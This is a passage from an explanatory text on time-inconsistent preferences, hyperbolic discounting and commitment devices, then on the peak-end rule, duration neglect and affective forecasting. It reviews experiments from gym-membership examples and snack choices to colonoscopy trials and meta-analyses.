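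Strotz's result applies to people whose weights depend only on the delay. Someone who gives extra weight to money in December, whenever we ask her, is not an exponential discounter, but she has no reason to change her plans as December approaches.

### The gym membership

A person who knows that her preferences will reverse may plan differently from one who doesn't. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain the difference with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. The person weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+t), so the whole plan is worth

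−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

at the start, and she would like to carry it out. Once she has joined, the fee is in the past and the exercise is immediate. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0.

| Course of action | Value before joining | Value after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | – |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise and enjoy the benefit | +1 | −1 |

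An exponential discounter can't get into this position. If the whole plan has positive value to her at the start, then −1 − 16γ + 30γ² > 0, so γ(30γ − 16) > 1. Since γ is positive, 30γ − 16, the value of exercising once she has joined, must be positive too.

Skalse and Abate define three ways other people might plan. A resolute planner works out the best plan from her starting point and carries it out, whatever she would prefer later. She joins the gym and exercises. A naive planner works out the best plan again at every step and takes its first step, assuming she will take the rest. She joins the gym and then goes home, which leaves her worse off than if she had never joined. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will do later and chooses the best step given that prediction. She predicts that she would not exercise, so she doesn't join. She saves the fee but misses a plan she thinks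 is worth carrying out.

These three ways of planning always lead to the same behaviour under exponential discounting, but with any other kind of discounting they can differ, as they do here, even though all three people have the same rewards and discount function. To infer the rewards from the behaviour, a machine would therefore have to take into account which kind of planner the person is. And if the machine could turn a naive planner into a resolute one, it would first have to decide whether the earlier self who made the plan has any authority over the later self who has to do the exercise.

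### Impatience as a response to risk

It can be reasonable to prefer the stranger's immediate offer, because he may not come back tomorrow. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this kind of doubt can produce exactly the hyperbolic formula. Suppose there is a constant risk λ per day that the promise will fail, so the chance that it still holds after t days is e^(−λt). Someone who knows λ and cares only about the expected amount of money will discount exponentially, with γ = e^(−λ).

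If she doesn't know λ, she has to average over its possible values. Suppose she thinks that small risks are more likely than large ones, and that her probabilities for λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the promise still holds after t days is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

A person who discounts in this way for this reason need not be time-inconsistent. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that she should lower her estimate of the risk as time passes and the promise holds. The estimate starts at k and falls to k/(1 + kt) after t days. With k at 0.2 per day, it is less than 0.003 per day after a year. When day 365 arrives and the stranger is still there with the money, she will gladly wait one more day for the extra $100,000, as she had planned. She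 can therefore answer the two offers differently without abandoning a plan.

So we can't show that someone is time-inconsistent by comparing her choices about this week with her choices about next year, if she makes both today. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, used three questions to separate the possibilities:

1. Today: what is the smallest payment in one week that you would accept instead of $100 now?
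2. Today: what is the smallest payment in five weeks that you would accept instead of $100 in four weeks?
3. Four weeks later: what is the smallest payment in one week that you would accept instead of $100 now?

If a person gives the same answer to questions 1 and 2, her preferences are stationary, meaning only the gap between the payments matters to her. If she gives the same answer to 1 and 3, her preferences are time-invariant, meaning they don't depend on the date. If she gives the same answer to 2 and 3, which concern the same two payments, she is time-consistent. Any two of these properties imply the third. Many experiments have asked only the first two questions and treated different answers as a sign of time inconsistency. This assumes that people's answers to the first question would stay the same from month to month.

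Halevy put all three questions to first-year economics students in Vancouver, using lists of choices and real payments, and analysed 117 students in one experiment and 59 in another. At least half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences too. If exactly half the students were inconsistent, someone using only the usual two questions would have missed about a quarter of all students, who changed their minds despite having stationary preferences, and wrongly counted about an eighth as inconsistent. Halevy suggests that students' need for cash may have varied in ways they couldn't fully predict, which would change their answers without any present bias.

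### Snacks chosen a week ahead

A better test is to let people make a plan and then offer them the same choice again on the day. Read and van Leeuwen did this with 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They told the employees they would bring each of them a free snack in a week and asked which one they would like. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. A week later they came back and, without mentioning the earlier choice, told everyone to take whichever snack they wanted.

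In advance, 99 participants chose fruit and 101 chose an unhealthy snack. On the day, about 70 of the 99 took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about five of the 101 switched to fruit.

People might have switched because they were hungrier the second time. To check this, Read and van Leeuwen made some of their visits straight after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. This gave them four groups of 50:

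| Hungry when planning? | Hungry on the day? | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 82% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 69% |
| No | No | 74% | 62% |

Hunger on the day made people more likely to switch. But most of the people who had planned to eat fruit also switched in the two groups whose hunger was the same on both occasions. They could have predicted what they would want from what they wanted when they made the plan. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers feel how strong the craving is but expect their future selves to resist it.

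Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reply that people with consistent preferences could have produced the same totals. Suppose that on 80% of days a person slightly prefers the unhealthy snack, by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% she feels gorged and strongly prefers fruit, by 5 units. If she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, the unhealthy snack has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she sensibly orders fruit. If 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know which kind of day it will be, then 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 50%, choose fruit in advance. On the day only 20% do, and nobody switches from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

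Strack and Taubinsky prove that whenever a person chooses between two options, a change of plan contradicts time consistency only if she would always choose, on the day, the option she rejected in advance. If there is any chance that she would keep to her plan, we can explain the plan by supposing that she would strongly prefer the planned option in those cases. About three in ten of the people who planned to eat fruit did eat it, so the totals don't contradict time consistency. Because each person chose only once on the day, we can't tell whether any individual would always have switched.

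This shows that consistent preferences are possible, but it doesn't make them likely. It seems odd that so many people would order an apple as insurance against a rare but powerful craving for one. The table also shows that, among people who would be hungry on the day, those who were hungry when they planned were half as likely to order fruit as those who had just eaten. This is hard to explain without some kind of error, because someone with accurate expectations would have ignored her present hunger, which had nothing to do with the following week.

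### Effort and money

Unpredictable circumstances are a more serious explanation for reversals when the choice is about work, because people's free time varies from week to week. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on work. It recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study and based its main analysis on 80 of them. Participants did tedious tasks, either transcribing blurry strings of Greek letters or completing rows in a game of Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the study received $100 at the end, so participants were choosing only when to do the work.

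In the first week, participants divided the tasks between the second week and the third. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, they divided them again. Both times they chose at several exchange rates, with each task done early saving between half a task and one and a half tasks later. The experimenters then drew one decision at random and made the participant carry it out.

On average, people planned to do 26.59 tasks on the earlier date, but when that date came they chose to do 24.12. This implies a β of 0.888, which means effort today weighs about 13% more than the same effort later. The typical participant put off about two minutes of work for a week.

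The same people also divided $20 between an earlier and a later payment. Their choices implied a β of 0.974, or 0.988 counting only the choices between payments three weeks apart. People can save money they receive today, and they can borrow or draw on savings while they wait for a later payment, so their choices about payments may reveal little about when they want to consume. They may also take money early because they don't trust the experimenter to pay later. Augenblick and colleagues removed most of the reasons for distrust and found little of the present bias over money seen in earlier studies. A person's β for effort was almost unrelated to her β for money, with a correlation of −0.05.

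Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer published a meta-analysis in 2021 of 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method of dividing a budget between dates. They found that people were present-biased on average, but that the estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else. They also found signs that researchers had selectively reported estimates showing present bias. Correcting for this reduced the difference between the two kinds of reward.

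These estimates all depend on assumptions about what people learned between the plan and the day. Strack and Taubinsky showed how much these assumptions matter with a constructed example close to the Berkeley data. In it, people plan to do half of a job on the first date, but when the date comes they choose to do 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Under the usual assumptions, β is 0.82 if the cost of effort rises with the square of the amount of work, and 0.67 if it rises with the cube. Other assumptions fit the same data equally well and give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 would mean that people give extra weight to the future. The most extreme values depend on whether a busy week tends to be followed by an even busier one or by a quieter one. Without those cases, the range is still 0.41 to 1.11, which includes 1, the value for perfect consistency.

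In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can get around this problem and identify time inconsistency if people can put a price on their options. The price has to be in something whose value to them won't change between the plan and the day, such as money they will receive much later. A consistent person with accurate expectations may change her price when she learns what kind of day it is, but on average her price on the day will equal the one she gave in advance. The person who sometimes feels gorged would pay 0.2 in advance to have fruit. On the day, she would pay 5 for it one time in five and 1 to avoid it the other four times, which also averages 0.2. If people's prices on the day are higher or lower on average than their prices in advance, new information can't explain the difference.

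Cerrone and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this principle. Over three consecutive days, 115 people did online typing tasks for wages they received on the third day. Each day they chose how many tasks to do at various wages, both that day and on later days. They assigned 14% more tasks to future days than to the present day, an average difference of 4.17 tasks. Depending on the analysis, the estimate of β was between 0.70 and 0.79 for effort. For money it was between 0.95 and 1.09, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1. Because participants were weighing effort against money, this is stronger evidence of present bias than the change of plan at Berkeley, although three days is a short time and the tasks were again trivial.

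The experimenters also asked people to predict their own later choices. They predicted a gap of 3.09 tasks between future days and the present day, but the actual gap was 4.17. Economists describe such predictions with a second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), which is what a person believes her β will be in future. β̂ is 1 for a naive planner and equals β for a fully sophisticated one. In this experiment β̂ was between 0.80 and 0.88, so people knew about their bias but underestimated it.

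Laboratory experiments may also understate present bias because participants' choices are seldom certain to take effect, whereas a person who decides to skip the gym almost always skips it. In the Berkeley study, each choice a participant made on the day had only a 9% chance of being the one she had to carry out. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found much greater present bias when they knew their choice would take effect.

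### Paying to be held to a plan

Of the three planners at the gym, only the sophisticated one has a reason to restrict her later choices. Suppose she could sign a contract that charged her 2 if she joined and then went home. Once she had joined, going home would be worth −2 and exercising −1, so she would exercise. She would never pay the charge, and the plan would be worth +1 to her at the start, so she would sign. A naive planner would see no point in the contract, because she already expects to exercise. If people ask for such restrictions, that suggests their preferences reverse and they know it.

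Augenblick and colleagues offered their participants a restriction of this kind in the fourth week. Anyone who accepted had a 90% chance, instead of 10%, of having to follow one of the plans she made in advance. When neither choice cost money, 47 of the 80 participants (59%) accepted, which in a group of this size is not clearly different from chance. But earlier in the study, those who accepted had cut an average of 3.58 tasks from their plans when the day came, against 0.89 for those who refused. When the restriction cost 25 cents, 91% turned it down. With only a few minutes of work at stake, it may not have been worth much more than that even to someone who understood her own bias perfectly.

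In a field experiment published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a savings total the client had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

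Before making the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between hypothetical payments at different dates. About 47% gave inconsistent answers, and about 60% of the inconsistencies were in the direction of present bias. Women whose answers showed present bias were more likely to open the account. Halevy's results call questions of this kind into doubt, yet the answers predicted what some people did with their own money. Present bias could explain why these women opened the account, but a woman might also have wanted to keep her savings out of reach of her relatives.

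The link between commitment and self-knowledge is also weaker than the gym example suggests. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced their demand for commitment. Strack and Taubinsky show that data on who accepts a commitment don't remove the ambiguity in experiments on changes of plan, and that the Berkeley data on commitment barely narrow the range of possible values of β.

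Another reason people seldom pay for commitment may be that they are too optimistic about how much time they will have. Someone who believes that next week will be quiet puts work off until then and sees no need for a contract to make her do it. Gibson and colleagues tested this by giving people information about their own past choices. The results were consistent with this optimism and ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency. The researchers suggest that such information could reduce procrastination. An assistant that remembered what its user had planned in previous weeks and what she actually did could give her the same information and leave the decision to her.

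## How memory summarises an experience

A person deciding whether to repeat an experience can rely only on her memory of it. In the early 1990s Kahneman and other psychologists began to compare what people reported moment by moment with how they judged the whole episode afterwards. The length of an episode made surprisingly little difference to the later judgement, while its most intense moment and its last moment predicted that judgement well. Later research supports the finding about length, with some exceptions. The special role of the peak and the end is less secure, because the average of all the moments often predicts memory just as well.

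### Adding up an episode or sampling it

Recall that the experienced utility of an episode of length T is

∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt.

The peak-end rule approximates remembered utility by

½[m(peak) + m(end)],

where m(peak) is momentary utility at the most extreme moment of the episode and m(end) is momentary utility at its last. The integral grows with the length of the episode. The peak-end formula does not contain T at all, so a longer episode gets a different score only if the extra time changes the peak or the end. This is how the rule accounts for duration neglect, the finding that length has little effect on how people remember an episode.

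Suppose we measure pain with positive numbers, so lower is better. In a short episode, a person's pain stays at 8 for 60 seconds. A long episode starts with the same 60 seconds, then continues for another 30 seconds while the pain falls steadily from 8 to 6. The short episode contains 8 × 60 = 480 units of pain. Pain averages 7 over the extra 30 seconds, which adds 7 × 30 = 210 units.

| | Short episode | Long episode |
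|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 480 | 690 |
| Peak-end score | 8 | 7 |
| Average pain | 8 | 7.7 |

The long episode contains 44% more pain, but its peak-end score is better. Its average pain is also lower, though by less. A machine that minimised total pain would stop after 60 seconds, while one that minimised remembered pain would add the extra 30 seconds.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, use a series of painful injections to explain why total pain seems the right measure of an episode. Most people would agree that the difference between suffering nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth. Anyone who agrees is committed to adding up the pain of each moment. Adding also guarantees what they call temporal monotonicity, the principle that extra moments of pain can only make an episode worse. An average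 breaks this principle whenever the extra moments are milder than the average of the earlier ones.

Adding discomfort to an experience can make people judge it less unpleasant. In a 1992 study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. Adding the 4 lowers the average rating only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the peak-end score (the average of the highest and last ratings) from 8 to 6, which better matches people's judgements. Across all the lists, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. However, participants were judging ratings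 attributed to someone else, not discomfort they had felt themselves.

### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested the idea by giving 32 male students at the University of California a choice about real pain. In a short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In a long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters raised the temperature by about one degree. The water was still unpleasant at the end, but distinctly less so for most students. The order of the trials varied among students.

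The students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. A student who wanted to minimise his pain would have chosen the short one, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus more.

During each trial the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and over the last 30 seconds of the long trial the average fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in those 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one. The peak-end rule predicts this near-even split, because without a better ending the two trials have about the same score.

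The choices had little to do with mistakes about time. Seventeen students said correctly that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it had been shorter. Their answers about length correlated only 0.16 with their choices, compared with 0.80 for their answers about which trial had caused more discomfort overall. On average, they wrongly believed that the long trial had caused less discomfort. One student, after comparing the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

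Kahneman and colleagues don't think the students were willing to suffer a little more in return for a pleasanter memory. Nothing the students said suggested such a trade, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down. To check whether using the dial had drawn attention to the worst and last moments, they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants still chose the long trial.

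Shadmehr (2013) describes a similar preference in an experiment on physical effort. People preferred producing a force that tailed off gradually to one that ended quickly, even though they had to work for longer.

### What happens to the minutes

A choice between two trials shows that people don't simply add up their pain, but it reveals little about what they do instead. To study this, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students twelve short films without plots. Six were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as one of an amputation. Each film had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length, and each student saw half the films in each version. While watching, students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt. After each film, they rated the overall pleasure or discomfort they had experienced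 from 0 to 100.

For the pleasant films, the average rating was 50 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If students had been adding up their pleasure, tripling the length should have raised the ratings much more. Two of the films, a puppy playing with a flower and waves breaking on a beach, got lower ratings when they lasted longer, although nearly all of the extra footage was still pleasant. Only 16 students saw each version of a film, so the results for single films are weak evidence.

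The long versions of the unpleasant films got worse ratings, 65 against 55. But the slider showed that students felt worse and worse as these films went on, so the long versions had worse peaks and endings. Once the researchers took the peak and the end into account, the correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for the unpleasant films and 0.06 for the pleasant ones. The students had noticed the difference in length, estimating that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman conclude that people know how long an episode lasted but give its length little weight when they evaluate it, because a few vivid moments come to mind first. They compare memory to a set of photographs rather than a film.

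The same data give less support to the "end" part of the peak-end rule. For the pleasant films, the peak and the end each helped to predict the overall rating. For the unpleasant films, the peak alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the overall rating, and combining it with the end reduced this to 0.69. The unpleasant films got steadily worse, so their peak and end were nearly the same, and the experiment could hardly separate the effects of the two. The researchers also calculated the average of each student's slider readings, but they report only that it "offered no new information". The results count against the idea that people add up every moment, but leave open whether they relied on two moments or averaged all of them.

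### Colonoscopies

In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman studied the same question in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes and the lithotripsies between 18 and 51, according to Shadmehr. Patients reported the intensity of their pain throughout, and afterwards judged the total pain of the procedure. These judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant, even though accurate judgements of total pain would have risen with length.

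An early analysis of 101 of the colonoscopies found the same pattern when patients looked back a month later. The doctors and nurses had not seen the patients' ratings, but their estimates of how much a patient had suffered also depended on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration.

These patients' endings were not assigned at random. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) provided a stronger test by randomising the ending for 682 patients. Once the tube was fully inserted, a member of staff opened a sealed envelope. For half the patients, it contained an instruction to let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable but much less painful than what comes before. The staff behaved as usual, and the patients did not know which group they were in.

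| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients whose colonoscopy was extended with a milder ending remembered it as better by about half a point out of ten, and fewer of them ranked it below experiences such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. This is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory, but weaker evidence that patients preferred more pain to less. The extended procedures were on average less than a minute longer, and average pain multiplied by duration was almost the same in the two groups, at about 99 and 97. The extra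 time must have added some discomfort for any one patient, but by chance the extended group had slightly less pain earlier in the procedure.

The return rates are also less impressive than their reputation. Over about five years of follow-up, 53% of patients given the extended ending had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of those given the standard one. That difference is small enough to be chance. It became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether it found anything abnormal. After this adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended ending, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%. Patients who were likely to come back anyway did so at the same rate in both groups. Among those who were unlikely to, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32%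 after the standard one. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) describes the return rates as significantly higher and does not mention the adjustment, though Armitage's main concern is that patients would not have consented to the extra discomfort.

### Why averaging is hard to rule out

In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Its correlation with duration was 0.10.

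*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes the method that most studies of the peak-end rule use. Participants rate their feelings continuously during an experience and give an overall rating afterwards. Researchers then look for the features of the continuous ratings that best predict the overall rating. The effects of the peak and the average are hard to separate, because an episode with a terrible peak is usually bad on average as well. In two earlier studies of daily life, peaks correlated with the average at 0.79 to 0.84, and ends at 0.60 to 0.69.

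Suppose people judge episodes only by their average, with some random error, so that their ratings correlate with the average at 0.7. If peaks correlate with the average at 0.8, they will correlate with the ratings at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, even though nobody paid them special attention. A researcher who measured only the peaks would see a strong effect. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites a more general result by Irina Cojuharenco and Dmitry Ryvkin. They showed that the peak-end rule and simple averaging coincide when people differ in how they feel and feelings persist from one moment to the next, which are both true of most experiences.

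Duration neglect is also consistent with people remembering only the average, because an average ignores length too. In the cold-water experiment, the long trial had lower average pain than the short one for everyone who felt relief at the end, and about the same average for those who felt none, so someone who remembered only the average would have made the same choices.

Experimenters can distinguish between the two rules by designing episodes for which the rules give different results. Each row of this table describes an imaginary episode with one minute at each level of pain.

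| Pain in each minute | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, 2, 2, 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 8, 7, 7, 4 | 26 | 6.5 | 6 |

Two episodes with minute-by minute pain ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 contain the same minutes in a different order. People who remember the average will judge them equally painful, while people who follow the peak-end rule will remember the rising pain as much worse. Episodes rated 8, 2, 2, 4 and 8, 7, 7, 4 have the same length, peak and end, so only people who take account of the middle will remember them differently. Dan Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998) varied the pattern and duration of pain to see how each affected memory. Even in such experiments, a preference for falling pain could come from a liking for improvement, with no special weight on the last moment.

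The colonoscopy trial randomised the ending, so it offers a rough test of this kind. Each extra point of average pain went with about 0.7 of a point more remembered discomfort. The extended group's average pain was 0.2 points lower, which would explain only about 0.15 of the half-point drop in remembered discomfort. The rest looks like an effect of the ending itself. But the margin of error on the half-point drop runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the lower average pain alone could still explain the result.

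### The evidence as a whole

The largest review of this literature is *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak and end of an experience had a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) with people's later evaluation of it. This effect was stronger than that of the beginning, the least intense part or the overall trend, and it held up under a wide range of conditions. The effect of duration was close to zero. But the effect of the overall average was about as large as that of the peak and end.

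The meta-analysis supports duration neglect but does little to settle whether people use the peak-end rule or the average. A correlation of 0.58 is about what the invented example above produced for people who used only the average. It is also possible that people sample a few moments, which are usually representative. The peak-end rule would then be an easy way to estimate an average, and it would mislead people mainly when an episode had an unusual peak or ending.

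Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, surveyed 324 patients a few minutes after they had seen a doctor. Trust in the doctor had a correlation of 0.861 with patients' ratings of the end of the visit, 0.839 with ratings of its general course and 0.830 with ratings of its high points. These differences are so small that it would be rash to conclude anything about memory from them, especially as patients gave all the ratings in one sitting.

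The other study seems to favour the peak-end rule strongly. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn either four or eight words with a phone app. The students' overall feeling about the task correlated at 0.761 with the average of the peak and the end, but at only 0.314 with the average of all the screens. However, the students rated the individual screens after the task, while watching a recording of it, so their overall impression may have influenced those ratings. In a second experiment with 56 students, a more attractive completion screen or final screen made people remember the task more favourably, but it would also have raised the average across all screens.

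Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested statistically whether peaks and ends predict memory among people with the same average. This takes a large sample because the three measures are closely related. Most earlier studies of daily life had fewer than 80 participants, and some found no effect of peaks or ends after controlling for the average. Scharbert and colleagues used four samples from Germany and Poland, with 1,889 people in all. Participants reported how they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, producing 131,575 reports, and then judged how happy they were or had been.

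Peaks and ends did influence these judgements beyond their contribution to the average. The size of the influence depended on whether the question was general, such as whether the person agreed with "In general, I feel happy", or directed people to more specific times. It also depended on how broadly the researchers defined a peak or an end. The best or worst week and the last week had more influence than the best or worst moment and the last moment. This differs from the original rule, since a week is a quarter of the whole period and its score is an average of many reports. When people judge a month, they seem to give extra weight to stretches much longer than a single moment.

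The bias may also be small over a single day. In *How was your day?* (2020), Neubauer and colleagues compared people's reports during the day with their evening ratings of the whole day. The two agreed fairly well. People remembered their bad feelings as more intense than they had reported at the time, and their ratings leaned slightly towards the worst and most recent of those feelings. The exaggeration was smaller in older people.

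### Where the rule weakens

The classic experiments used short, intense, mostly unpleasant episodes with an obvious end. Li and colleagues collect results from other kinds of experience, and in several of these the average predicts memory better. Talya Miron-Shatz asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a day episode by episode and to judge the day as a whole. The average feeling, weighted by each episode's length, best predicted this overall judgement. People largely ignored how the day ended, and the peak mattered mainly when they compared the day with others. The episode reports were also memories, so this test is less direct than asking people how they feel at the time.

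Simon Kemp and colleagues studied holidays of 2 to 16 days. People's average happiness over the days best predicted how happy they remembered being, both straight after the holiday and a month later. The length of the holiday made almost no difference. A 2007 study by Elin Rode and colleagues found a similar pattern in memories of meals, with clear duration neglect but hardly any effect of the peak or the end. Strijbosch and colleagues tested the peak-end rule in *From Experience to Memory* (2019) on complex experiences that mixed different emotions, and the average was again the best predictor. For people with rheumatoid arthritis, recalled pain was related to the average pain as well as to the peak and the end.

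One reason may be that everyday experiences have less distinct peaks and often no clear ending. What counts as an ending also depends on what people expect to happen next. Fredrickson had pairs of strangers talk for three half-hour sessions, and told some that the acquaintance would end that day and others that it would continue. Feelings during the last conversation closely matched judgements of the whole relationship among people who thought it was over. There was no such match among people who expected to meet again, although their last conversation was just as recent.

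People can also discount a peak when they learn how things turned out. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman put people in simulated queues. Those who joined an unusually short queue felt hopeful and stayed in a good mood for a long time, even if the queue moved slowly. When they gave up hope of being served quickly, their mood turned sharply negative, and their judgement of the whole wait reflected only this disappointment.

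Duration neglect has limits. Kahneman and colleagues expected length to matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people had anticipated. Ariely and George Loewenstein showed in 2000 that people give more weight to duration when something draws their attention to it. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that people take duration into account for familiar experiences, such as a ringing telephone, probably because they know how long these usually last. In a 2009 study by Michael Liersch and Craig McKenzie, duration neglect disappeared when people saw an episode as a graph instead of a list of numbers. These results fit Fredrickson and Kahneman's view that people have information about an episode's length but fail to use it.

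Memory also changes over time. A study of holidays by Geng and colleagues found that the peak and the end predicted people's evaluations soon afterwards, but this link weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks later. From then on, people relied more on general knowledge about the event and less on its details. The evidence is limited because the study was small, used daily reports and did not control for the average.

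The film experiments had already given a hint of this. In a second study, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students rank the films after seeing them all, but told only half in advance that they would have to. The other half had to rely on memory, and ranked the puppy film higher and a film of a flight over an African landscape lower than the warned students did. In the first study, the puppy film had been the least enjoyable of the pleasant films to watch. The researchers suspect that the unwarned students were judging how pleasant a puppy or a landscape sounded rather than recalling how the films had felt.

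## When wanting, expecting and enjoying come apart

Memories matter because people use them to decide what to do next. Someone remembers a past holiday, uses that memory to predict how another would feel, and chooses accordingly. The new holiday then leaves its own memory. Psychologists have found errors at each step of this loop. Without these errors, people's choices would gradually come to match what they enjoy. A product that learns from what people use will learn the errors too.

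### The holiday people want to repeat

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students before, during and after their spring holiday. Two weeks before it, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it and how strongly they would feel five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions. During the holiday, which lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to rate their current enjoyment and the same emotions. They answered the same questions again a few days after returning and four weeks after the holiday. About a week later, they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

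Students who enjoyed the holiday more at the time were keener to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed expected, momentary and remembered enjoyment together, only remembered enjoyment predicted the wish to go again. Momentary enjoyment seemed to matter only through its effect on memory, even though its measure was by far the most reliable of the three because it averaged dozens of reports.

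Forty-one students are too few to show that momentary enjoyment has no influence of its own. The final memory rating also had an advantage as a predictor, because students gave it only about a week before saying whether they would go again, and both answers were overall judgments of the holiday. Students who said they would go again might not have booked a trip. Still, the result agrees with the cold-water experiment, in which most students chose to repeat the trial with more pain.

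Students also expected and remembered stronger feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, than they reported during the holiday. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the neutral stretches between notable events. Expectations also seemed to influence memory, since students who had looked forward to the holiday more tended to remember it as better than their reports at the time suggested.

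### Forecasting from a different state

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings, such as the predicted utility of a holiday, an affective forecast. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes a common error in these forecasts, which it calls projection bias. People know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate how much.

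Write u(c, s) for the utility a person gets from consuming c when she is in state s, which might be hungry, cold or used to being rich. If she is now in state s′, her forecast is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′), with α between 0 and 1.

The forecast is a mixture of how she will really feel and how she would feel about the same thing today. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes that her tastes will never change.

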